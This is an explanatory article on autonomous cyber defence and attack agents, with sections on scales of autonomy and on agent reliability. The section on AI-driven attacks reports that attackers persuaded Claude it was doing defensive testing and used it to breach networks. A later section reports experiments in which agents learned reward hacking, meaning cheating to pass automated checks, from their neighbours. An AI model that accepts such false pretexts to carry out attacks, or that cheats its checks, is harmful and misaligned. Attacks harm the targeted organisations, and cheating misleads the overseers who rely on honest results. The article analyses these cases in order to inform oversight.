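# Human oversight of autonomous cyber systems: operating without constant supervision, and where it fails

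## What an autonomous cyber system is

An autonomous cyber system is one or more software agents that observe computer networks, program code or online services, choose steps towards a goal, and carry them out without a person directing each step. The goal may be to keep intruders out of a hospital's network, repair a flaw in a widely used program, or break into someone else's computers.

Interest in such systems comes largely from the gap between noticing an attack and responding to it. On the eve of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia released HermeticWiper, malicious software that deletes what a computer needs to start. Engineers analysed the code within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war, according to a 2023 joint report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute. The two institutions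 define autonomous cyber defence as systems that protect an organisation by hardening its computers, detecting threats, responding to intrusions and recovering from them, all "without direct human tasking". The definition covers only systems that stay inside the organisation's own network and act within authorised bounds. It excludes agents that attack, though they work through much the same cycle of steps.

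### Basic vocabulary

Many organisations leave the defence of their computers to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for attacks and responds to them. The team works from logs, which are running records of events such as logins, file transfers and program starts. Detection software scans the logs and raises an alert when something may be wrong. An analyst then investigates the alert and often finds an innocent cause.

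A credential proves an identity to a computer. It can be a password, a digital key, or a token that one program presents to another. A permission allows the credential's holder to do something, such as read a file or shut down a server. Agents need both. An agent that only has permission to read logs can report an intruder but cannot shut one out. Permission to disconnect machines would let it do so, but it could then also disconnect the wrong machines.

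A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, an exploit is the input or program that uses it, and a patch is a code change that removes the flaw.

### The cycle of sensing, planning, acting and checking

Suppose a defence agent is running in a company's network at three in the morning. It receives a record that someone has signed in to a payroll clerk's laptop from outside the office with the correct password, and that the laptop has opened a connection to a server it has never used before. This is the sensing step. The agent can conclude little from the record alone, because the clerk may be working late before a deadline, or a thief may have the password.

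The agent therefore plans what to find out. It gathers the account's logins over the past month, the list of programs now running on the laptop and the volume of data leaving it. The agent chose these three checks and their order itself, though agents vary in how much they can choose. The logs show a program that started one minute after the login and is copying payroll files to an address outside the company. The agent now rates an attack as likely and compares its options, which might be to alert the SOC and wait, disable the account, or disconnect the laptop.

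It isolates the laptop by sending a command to the machine's security software, which then blocks every network connection except one to the SOC.

Then the agent checks whether the copying has stopped, whether the laptop still responds to other machines, and whether the clerk's password is appearing anywhere else. The last check matters because isolating a machine does not cancel a password. An intruder who still has it can log in from another computer, which creates a new record and starts the cycle again. A thorough check also covers damage that the action itself may do. If the company uses that laptop to pay its staff at six o'clock, isolating it to stop the theft also stops the wages from being paid.

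### What changes around the agent

The agent's environment changes while it works. Software updates may change how a program writes its logs or cause it to open new connections, which can look like an intrusion. Updates are likely to become more frequent. The security news site The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" because AI tools are quickly uncovering long-hidden flaws. Users' behaviour changes too. When a clerk moves to another department or travels abroad, a login that was once suspicious can become routine. The network's layout also changes as the company adds servers or buys another firm.

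An autonomous cyber system faces a harder problem than a Go player, who has at most 361 legal moves and sees the whole board. Even ten computers, each with ten programs that each have ten security settings, offer a thousand possible actions, according to CSET and the Turing Institute. Some of what the system needs to know about the network may be hidden, and some of what it observes may be false, either through error or because an attacker planted it.

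Attackers also respond to the defence. They can switch to another password or machine when they notice the first has stopped working, and they can attack the agent itself. A NATO research group that the two institutes quote expects enemy malware to try to find and destroy defence agents, and concludes that the agents must be stealthy and keep learning.

### Three families of agent

Some autonomous cyber systems are defence agents trained in simulated networks by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Training takes place in simulation because an untrained agent's mistakes would do serious damage to a live network. The second round of the CAGE competition series used a network of thirteen computers. An agent received 62 observations, most of them about whether machines appeared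 clean or infected, and had 158 possible actions for monitoring the network, cleaning machines or setting up decoys. The simulated attackers followed a preset plan. The winning entry used only 36 of the actions, and its neural networks had 20,938 adjustable numbers in total, compared with 8.2 million in the Go program AlphaGo.

These agents quickly make narrow choices, such as which machine to contain or which firewall rule to change. They perform poorly on unfamiliar networks, according to *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point. CSET and the Turing Institute surveyed the field in 2023 and found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use.

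A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools. The model is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write prose, commands and computer code. When the model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. The agent can process anything that comes as text, including source code, logs and error messages, and it can do whatever its credentials permit, such as editing a file, restarting a service, or opening or closing a network port. OpenAI's Aardvark, for instance, reads a project's source code, scans each new change for vulnerabilities, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and drafts patches.

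An agent from the CAGE contest would respond to the 3 a.m. login by picking from its fixed list of actions. A language-model agent could write a log search that no one had prepared, read the company's rules on remote work and explain its conclusion in a message to the SOC. This flexibility lets it do more kinds of useful work, but it also means that someone would have to foresee more possible actions in order to forbid them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the NCSC see three uses for AI in defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists them as hardening systems, improving the detection and investigation of threats, and automating the response.

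Most agents used in attacks are also language-model agents, run against networks without the owners' consent. They probe remote machines to observe which services are running, in which versions, and what error messages come back. They then run exploits, install malware, move from one machine to the next and copy data out. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in such attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that the agents worked faster than people without such tools, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

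One person can launch an attack agent with very little equipment, but a defence agent needs testing, integration with existing systems and the cooperation of a whole organisation. Dotterrer and colleagues consider this the critical asymmetry between the two sides.

### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the agents of 2026

The first public contest between fully autonomous cyber systems took place in Las Vegas in August 2016. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, had invited teams to build machines that could play capture the flag, a hacking game in which each side defends its own programs and breaks into its opponents' programs. According to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), seven systems played for almost ten hours on software written for the contest. Their builders watched with no connection to the machines.

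DARPA had simplified the systems' environment. The contest used a custom file format and a special operating system with only seven system calls, the requests programs make to an operating system, while Linux has more than 300. In *Mechanical Phish* (2018), Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, whose team came third, compare the event to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert and produced vehicles that would have struggled in a city. CSET and the Turing Institute judge that the systems were "not particularly autonomous" because people had prescribed most of the techniques in advance.

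The contest was nevertheless an early example of what happens when nobody can step in. Each time a system installed a patched program, it lost a round's worth of defence points. Shortly before the start, the Mechanical Phish team set their system to install every acceptable patch as soon as it was ready, a choice they could not change once play began. They later calculated that they would have won if their system had patched only the flaws it had learned to exploit. A system that did nothing would have narrowly beaten theirs. The eventual winner, Mayhem, broke down midway through the game, stopped producing new exploits and kept its lead by remaining inactive. These results come from one game under one set of scoring rules, but they show that more action by an agent does not necessarily mean better defence.

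Language models changed what such systems could work on. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software, including the network tool curl and the document library PDFBox. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study that draws on the contest's full records, reports that seven systems ran for about 143 hours in the final without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The systems had to find flaws, prove each one with an input that triggered it, and write patches that left the software working. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

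Those totals combine the work of all seven systems, so each system may have done less well on its own. The setting was easier than a live network in other ways. The organisers supplied test programs as entry points into the code, and a bad patch lowered a team's score but didn't disrupt service for real users. In three unscored rehearsals, teams and organisers found and fixed problems that would otherwise have caused failures in the final.

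Attackers took up the same technology within weeks of that final. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, run largely by its own model, Claude. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a Chinese state-sponsored group persuaded the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, aimed it at about 30 organisations and left 80 to 90 per cent of the operation to it. The attack breached several networks. Dotterrer and colleagues call this the first documented autonomous cyber attack, which slightly overstates its autonomy, since people still did 10 to 20 per cent of the work.

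By the end of 2026, AI systems no longer needed human help in some tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it on their own in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so the result measures their capabilities and is only weak evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do.

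Defence has moved more slowly. In July 2026 the NCSC announced Cyber Shield, a plan for "red" agents that probe British government networks and critical infrastructure for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend them in real time. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* notes that one of the plan's six functions, fixing vulnerabilities fully autonomously, does not yet exist. Machines wrote 43 successful patches in a contest, but writing a patch for a copy of a program is easier than installing it on a system while a hospital is using it. David Chismon of the NCSC has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to favour attackers in the short term.

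### The question that autonomy leaves open

In the payroll example, no analyst learns of the agent's choice until the laptop is offline. The same would be true of a thousand other choices that night. What must still be in place if a person does not direct each step?

CSET and the Turing Institute consulted experts in government, research and industry and arrived at six requirements for an autonomous cyber agent. The agent must adapt as threats change, and it must work in real networks that differ from the one in which it trained. Its owners must secure it against theft and tampering, because whoever controls the agent also controls its permissions. People must be able to observe it and understand what is going on, and they must be able to redirect it or shut it down. The system must also record its actions and the reasons for them, so that an auditor can later establish why it isolated a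 laptop, for example, and whether it was entitled to do so.

On this view, people no longer assign or complete individual tasks. They design, test and run the system, and serve as its "choreographers, examiners, coaches and auditors". The two institutes add that the agents may act too fast for people to audit.

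## How autonomy differs from automation, and how it is graded

The oversight an agent needs depends on how much it decides for itself, and the word "autonomous" is a poor guide to that. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks notes that "autonomous robot" can mean a Roomba vacuum cleaner to one person and a Terminator to another. Security vendors also use the word loosely. Some sell scanners under the label "autonomous AI" when the scanners only follow a fixed routine, according to Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*.

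### Definitions

Automation is the execution of steps that people set in advance, as when a program deletes temporary files every night. Autonomy is an agent's freedom to choose its own steps for a given task, in a given environment, under given permissions. Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, makes nearly the same distinction. A factory robot that repeats one weld thousands of times is automated, while an autonomous machine adapts to situations its designers never programmed it for. Mayoral-Vilches also requires choices based on "understanding, not just pattern matching", which is hard to apply because logs don't show whether an agent understood what it was doing. However, an investigator can compare the logged steps with the instructions people wrote to see which steps the agent chose itself.

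Some official definitions are broader. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design rules from the American aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a person used to perform. The agent that investigated the payroll clerk's laptop at 3 a.m. would count as automation, since analysts used to do that work, and so would a script that disconnects every laptop with an unusual login.

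On the narrower definition, autonomy depends on the agent, its task, its environment and the authority it has been given, so it can change while the agent's code stays the same. The payroll agent is allowed to decide how to investigate a login but not whether the company pays a ransom. On a factory network with unfamiliar machines, the agent would have the same permissions but might use them badly. If the company withdrew the agent's permission to disconnect laptops, the agent could still investigate as before but would have to ask an analyst to disconnect them.

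The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, took a similar view of drones and other unmanned vehicles in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It wanted designers to consider a vehicle and its operators together, and warned against treating autonomy as a property of the vehicle alone. The board reasoned that humans supervise every such system at some level and that people design the limits in its software.

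### What an agent can do, may do and does do

Calling a system autonomous can mean that it is able to work without help, that it is allowed to act without asking, or that it actually works alone in use. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) calls the first self-sufficiency and the second self-directedness.

NASA's early Mars rovers could have done more on their own, but a failure would have been so costly that NASA had a sizeable team of engineers direct them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite error over-trust, where people let a machine operate freely in a situation that exceeds its abilities. A company would make that error if it trained a defence agent in a simulator and then let it disconnect any machine on a network unlike the simulated one.

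How an agent is used can differ from both what it can do and what it is allowed to do. Suppose the company requires an analyst to approve each isolation, but the analyst accepts every request within a second. In practice, the agent then decides alone. In another company, the agent may be allowed to isolate laptops without approval, but analysts who do not yet trust it may watch every case and often step in.

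Each point needs different evidence. Tests such as AISI's attacks on simulated networks measure what a model can do without help. An agent's configuration shows what it is permitted to do. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring this from the agent's orchestration code, the program that connects a model to its tools. The score covers the agent's possible impact and the oversight built into the code, and it avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. But while the code can show that an approval step exists, it takes records of real use to show whether anyone reads the requests.

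### The main scales

The oldest widely used scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels, summarized here from their best-known wording. At level 1 the person makes every decision without help. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

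The scale measures how much control the person keeps over a decision and how much the person learns about it. At level 5, the person approves an action before the computer takes it. Level 6 is a form of supervision in which the person can veto the action, and at level 7 the person reviews it afterwards. The scale does not measure the computer's competence, so a program that shut down a randomly chosen server every hour and told nobody would be at level 10. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

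*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), published the same year, set out a more detailed model that divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The model was meant to help them choose which functions to automate and how far, since automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it.

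The table grades the payroll agent on the four stages, once with permission to disconnect laptops and once with permission only to read logs.

| Stage | What happens | Agent may disconnect laptops | Agent may only read logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The agent collects past logins, running programs and data on outgoing traffic | High | High |
| Analysis | The agent rates an attack as likely | High | High |
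| Decision | Someone or something chooses between an alert, a disabled account and isolation | High: the agent chooses | Low: the agent recommends and an analyst chooses |
| Action | The laptop goes offline | High: the agent sends the command | None: an analyst sends it |

The two versions do identical work until the moment of decision, so a single grade would hide the difference between them. The four grades measure how much of each stage the machine performs, which shows where a person is absent but not how freely the machine chose its steps. A fixed rule that isolated any laptop with an unusual login and a new outside connection would also score high at every stage.

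Mayoral-Vilches adapts the car industry's six levels for self-driving vehicles to security work. Level 0 is work with no tools at all, which Mayoral-Vilches considers impossible in practice because even a terminal is a tool. At level 1, a person makes every decision and uses tools such as the network scanner Nmap. At level 2, a language model suggests a plan and a person carries it out. A level 3 system executes whole attack sequences in well-defined scenarios but needs a person for unusual cases, much as a level 3 car handles the motorway with a driver ready to take over. A level 4 system covers the full cycle under oversight, with little intervention. A level 5 system would handle every task in all conditions with nobody involved. Mayoral-Vilches knew of no such system in 2025 and thought one might never exist.

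This scale counts how many of four tasks a system performs by itself: planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating. Levels 4 and 5 both include all four, but differ in the range of conditions they cover and in whether people remain involved. Mayoral-Vilches holds that a system is not at level 5 if a person can veto its actions at any point. The top grade therefore depends on the owner's policy as well as the system's ability, since giving an analyst a stop button would move a level 5 system down to level 4.

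Other scales grade a system by the role left to people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) distinguishes three roles: an operator who performs or approves individual actions, a supervisor who watches the system and can halt it, and an accountable owner who sets policy and answers for the outcome. At levels L0 and L1, the operator does the work, with information or proposals from the machine. At L2, the machine acts once the operator approves. At L3, it acts within limits set in advance while the supervisor watches. At L4, only the accountable owner has a role.

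Ghanem assigns these levels to actions, so one defence agent can hold several at once. It may rank alerts at L4, since ranking changes nothing on the network. It may block a suspicious source at L3 if the block expires by itself. It may isolate a machine in active use, such as the clerk's laptop, at L3 only if the organisation has already tested automatic restoration, and otherwise needs approval at L2. Retraining the model that detects attacks requires the accountable owner's consent, because an attacker may have planted some of the new data.

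### Worms, antivirus programs and playbooks

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. A simple worm searches for computers with one particular flaw, breaks in, installs a copy and starts again. Nobody supervises it after its release, and its author may be unable to stop it. It is still automation, because the author fixed its steps. A worm that carried a language model and wrote a new exploit for each machine it found would be autonomous. Neither worm has the machine owners' permission. The attacker authorizes what it does, and the access it gains limits what it can do in practice.

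An antivirus program acts at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale when it quarantines a file (moves it to a place where it cannot run) and then notifies the user. An agent that plans an entire investigation but asks before isolating a laptop acts only at level 5, although it has made far more choices of its own. Bradshaw and colleagues similarly note that even the simplest machine can seem autonomous if its task and surroundings are narrow enough. A household thermostat, for example, needs no help as long as it stays in the kind of place it was made for.

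Security teams also use playbooks, prepared procedures for particular kinds of incident. A scripted playbook might disable an account, save a copy of the machine's memory and open a case for an analyst whenever a certain alert appears. People wrote every branch in advance, so it is still automation even if it has hundreds of branches. The agents in the CAGE contest picked from a fixed list of actions, but nobody specified their order, so the agents had some autonomy within a very small range of actions. A language model that reads an alert and selects one of twenty playbooks also has a little autonomy, because it chooses the procedure but not its steps.

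Among attack tools, the same test separates traditional web scanners from agents. A scanner crawls a site and flags whatever matches known patterns. An agent can decide which parts of the site look promising, write an exploit for them and interpret the result, as Mayoral-Vilches describes. People may launch either with a single command and leave it to run.

### The argument over "fully autonomous" products

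XBOW sells an AI system for penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its consent to find their flaws. The company reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which organisations reward people who report vulnerabilities. Mayoral-Vilches quotes the company as saying that its product is "fully autonomous" and "requires no human input". The company also said that its security team had reviewed the 1,060 findings before submitting them.

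Much of the checking was automatic too. If the system flagged a page that might run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser, another program opened the page in a browser and checked whether the code ran. In some cases a second language model checked the conclusions of the first. Mayoral-Vilches regards these checks as scripted tests that cannot settle unfamiliar cases, counts the review by people as human involvement even though it came after the search, and places such products at level 3 or 4.

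Whether the label fits depends on whether the task includes reporting flaws to the affected organisations. The system appears to have chosen its own steps when finding and demonstrating flaws, but it needed human approval before reporting them. The phrase "requires no human input" is therefore accurate for the search but misleading for the whole service.

The review is weaker evidence about the system's ability. Mayoral-Vilches takes it as a sign that people had to filter out mistakes, but XBOW attributed it to HackerOne's policy on automated tools, which would apply even to a tool that made no mistakes. Mayoral-Vilches does not give the share of findings that the reviewers rejected, which would help settle the question. Mayoral-Vilches also works for Alias Robotics, which develops a competing system called CAI, though the company describes CAI as "semi-autonomous" too.

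The main practical worry is that buyers will believe the label and stop supervising a tool that still needs supervision. Mayoral-Vilches argues this from experience in robotics and does not document a security buyer who did so, but the danger is plausible because saving staff time is a large part of what such products offer. AISI's tests of OpenAI's models and DARPA's second contest have weakened the technical case against the label. Mayoral-Vilches also argues that people should stay involved for ethical and legal reasons, for example to decide how to disclose a serious flaw, and those reasons still apply as models improve.

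### How people and agents divided the 2025 espionage campaign

The campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025 is a harder case, because people did much more than review results. They chose the targets, and the agents then worked largely alone within each phase of an attack, returning to the operators at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. According to Anthropic, people approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and made the final choice of which data to take.

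Anthropic gives times for two sequences. In one, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. In the other, extracting a database took the agents two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. People thus contributed about 1 to 14 per cent of the working time in these examples. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the effort in the whole operation, but that figure must also cover setting it up.

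Any such percentage depends on what one counts. Humans would account for close to zero per cent of individual actions, since the agents made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, but close to 100 per cent of the decisions to escalate an attack. The agents had wide autonomy over the steps within a phase and needed approval before the most consequential transitions between phases. A surrounding program built by the attackers tracked the attack's progress and managed those transitions, so part of the operation was automation in the strict sense.

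Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* collected the views of three academics. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called the operation "a hybrid model" and considered it closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. She said that people had supervised the critical decisions, that the model's errors had needed manual correction, and that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated, noting that state-backed groups have used automation for years. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial. He considered it new that the AI largely directed the sequence, with people assisting it.

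Mitrokotsa's point about supervised decisions concerns what the agents were allowed to do alone, and her point about errors concerns the limits of their ability. Only her comparison with scripts directly addresses whether the agents chose their own steps, and it is her least convincing reason. Anthropic reports that the model wrote exploits for flaws it had just discovered and worked out which stolen credentials opened which services, steps that a script's author could not have specified beforehand. However, only Anthropic had the full records, and the academics were judging its published account.

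Other writers have not settled on a label either. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes the agent as "semi-autonomous", while Dotterrer and colleagues call the attack autonomous. In November 2026, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system called exploit_agent to run what it considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). If Google is right that this attack was the first, the 2025 campaign was not fully automated.

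### The case against a single ladder

The Defense Science Board recommended in 2012 that the US military abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and found them unhelpful to designers, and even counterproductive, because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. The studies also implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, although it performs several functions at once and people may closely control some while delegating others. As a result, the board argued, designers had produced machines with particular functions but little general resilience.

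The payroll agent illustrates the objection, because no single level describes everything it might be doing at one moment. It might be collecting logs with nobody watching, isolating the laptop while an analyst can veto the action, and waiting for approval to cancel the clerk's password.

The board proposed examining a design in three ways instead of using levels. Designers would ask which functions to give to the computer and which to people at each rank, from vehicle operator to mission commander, and how that division changes between phases of a mission. They would also state the trade-offs openly, such as accepting brittleness in unfamiliar situations to get more precise results in familiar ones.

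Bradshaw and colleagues, who wrote in support of the board, added that the levels do not form a consistent order. A machine can have little ability and a great deal of freedom, or the reverse, and it is not obvious which is "more autonomous". They also objected that levels treat work as divided between people and machines, when much of it requires them to act together, and that a level number gives a software designer little guidance.

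Both works rest on expert judgement about physical machines, not on a controlled comparison of projects that did and did not use levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with an earlier critic that existing models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Their criticism also covers models built on stages of information processing, so replacing one scale with four does not fully answer it.

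However, people who do not design the system still need to compare it with others. A hospital choosing between two defence products cannot conduct the board's kind of analysis on each, and a regulator cannot write a rule about "highly autonomous" systems without saying which ones it covers. The FAA's design rules include a table of automation levels. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows how little common terminology exists for AI agents. OpenAI's definition emphasises that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasises that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. The paper also cites a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

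Defenders who share information about attacks have a similar gap in their vocabulary. They commonly use ATT&CK, a catalogue that gives each technique an identification number. In a report on the misuse of its models, Anthropic matched all 13,873 observations of malicious activity to categories in the catalogue. It found no numbers for an AI system that directs a whole attack, changes course in real time or acts with no human intervention, although these behaviours distinguished the most dangerous actors. An attack in which an agent chose every step could therefore look identical in the catalogue to one in which a person did.

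Grading actions instead of products addresses much of the board's objection and still allows comparison. Ghanem considers the question of whether a security tester should be autonomous badly posed, because the same tester may run exploits at L3 against an isolated copy of a system but need approval, at L2, to attack the live one. A buyer could ask two vendors for their grades on the same ten actions. Those grades would be only roughly comparable, because Ghanem lets each organisation define what counts as a severe consequence or an easily reversible action. A regulator who wanted L3 to mean the same thing in two hospitals would have to set those thresholds for both.

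## Which errors agents make when no one checks each step

A company that lets a defence agent isolate laptops without asking relies on the agent to be right when no one is checking. Test results are a limited guide to whether it will be, because most report an average, such as the share of tasks an agent completes. Two agents that each complete 90 per cent of their tasks can differ greatly in how predictably they fail and how much damage their failures do. If an agent always fails on the same kind of case, its owner can learn to keep those cases away from it, but this doesn't work if the agent fails at random. The damage may range from a mislabelled alert to a deleted database.

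### Reliability and average success

An agent is reliable if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task (consistency), copes with small changes (robustness), indicates when it is likely to be wrong (predictability), and does limited damage when it is wrong (safety). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes these four properties from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

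One way to measure consistency is to run each task several times, find the share of runs that succeed, p, and compute (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both complete 60 per cent of their work. One succeeds every time on six tasks out of ten and never on the other four, so it scores 1. The other has a 60 per cent chance on every task and, over many runs, scores 0.04. The owner of the consistent agent can give the four tasks it fails to a person. The inconsistent agent will succeed at least once in five attempts at a task 99 per cent of the time, but in all five only 8 per cent of the time, so a test that counts the best of several attempts overstates how reliable it is.

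Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if the conclusions it calls 80 per cent certain are right 80 per cent of the time. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An analyst needs discrimination to choose which verdicts to recheck. An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence in every verdict, and is right 70 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated but gives the analyst no help with that choice.

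The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues exclude it from their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. By their formula, an agent that behaves well in 99 runs and wipes a hospital's records in the hundredth would score 0.99 out of 1.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks required web searches and work with files, and another set of 26 simulated an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, rearranged the data and made some tools fail.

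Overall reliability improved only slightly in two years, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the others. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Most models coped well with failed tools and rearranged data, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. None of the tasks involved security, and the strongest models of late 2026 came out too late to be included. The study is therefore better evidence that reliability and average success can diverge than of how reliable a new defence agent would be.

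### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99 per cent of the time, and an error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at another. The chance that it gets all 100 steps right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If the agent finds and repairs nine in ten of its errors, one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success rises to about 90 per cent.

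If an agent errs on a fraction e of its steps and a fraction r of those errors are repaired, the chance of finishing n steps without a lasting error is (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. The table shows this chance for an agent that errs on 1 per cent of its steps.

| Steps in the task | No repairs | Nine errors in ten repaired | 99 errors in 100 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
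| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

On these assumptions, a task ten times as long requires the agent to leave a tenth as many errors unrepaired per step.

How often an agent completes whole tasks without error depends heavily on whether its errors are independent. If one investigation in 100 goes wrong at the start and every step in it is an error, the agent errs on 1 per cent of its steps, but 99 per cent of its investigations succeed. If every 100-step investigation contains exactly one error, the rate per step is also 1 per cent, but no investigation is free of error. Buyers can therefore learn little about whole tasks from a vendor's single-step accuracy alone.

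An early mistake can also spoil later steps that the agent performs correctly. In the payroll example, suppose the agent wrongly concludes that the clerk is travelling. It then treats the unfamiliar connection as hotel Wi-Fi, sees no reason to check the running programs, and closes the alert. Each later step is reasonable given the one before, so an analyst who looked only at the last step would find nothing wrong.

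A system's design can make such mistakes harder to undo. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a system that calls a language model three times. The first call chooses searches of the logs, the second summarises the results, and the third judges from the summary whether the alert is malicious. If the summary omits the one login that matters, the third call's verdict cannot take it into account. The third call can trigger another round of searches, but the experiment allowed only two rounds in total.

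The researchers tried this sequence with four small models, and it still gave significantly more accurate verdicts than asking the same model directly. The test used logs from one web server, covering half an hour during an attack and a quiet half-hour. Repeating the test many times can show whether the system gives the same answer to the same evidence, but not how it would handle the variety of alerts in a working SOC.

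An agent can fix some errors by trying again, as when it reruns a failed search, but it cannot take back a password it has sent to an attacker. It also has to notice an error before it can fix it, and it is less likely to notice if it checks its work with the same misunderstanding that caused the error.

Adding more agents may not remove the problem, since one agent's bad behaviour can spread to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

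Rejecting the bad work gave little protection. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of the agents still cheated. Agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty shared record: 70 per cent did so, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no earlier work. A company that has one agent review another's work should therefore consider whether other agents can still read rejected attempts.

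### How much agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how coding agents are speeding up the company's own AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The article also reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

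Comparing the two task lengths gives a rough check of the compounding model. If errors arrived independently at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. A success rate of 46 per cent would fall to 21 per cent, but OpenAI's estimate for the longer tasks is 35 per cent. The same calculation for March gives 5 per cent, against an estimate of 13 per cent. Agents may repair many of their errors, or they may fail on certain kinds of task whatever the length. The longer tasks may also differ from the shorter ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. It does suggest that compounding step-by-step error rates can make success on long tasks look less likely than it is.

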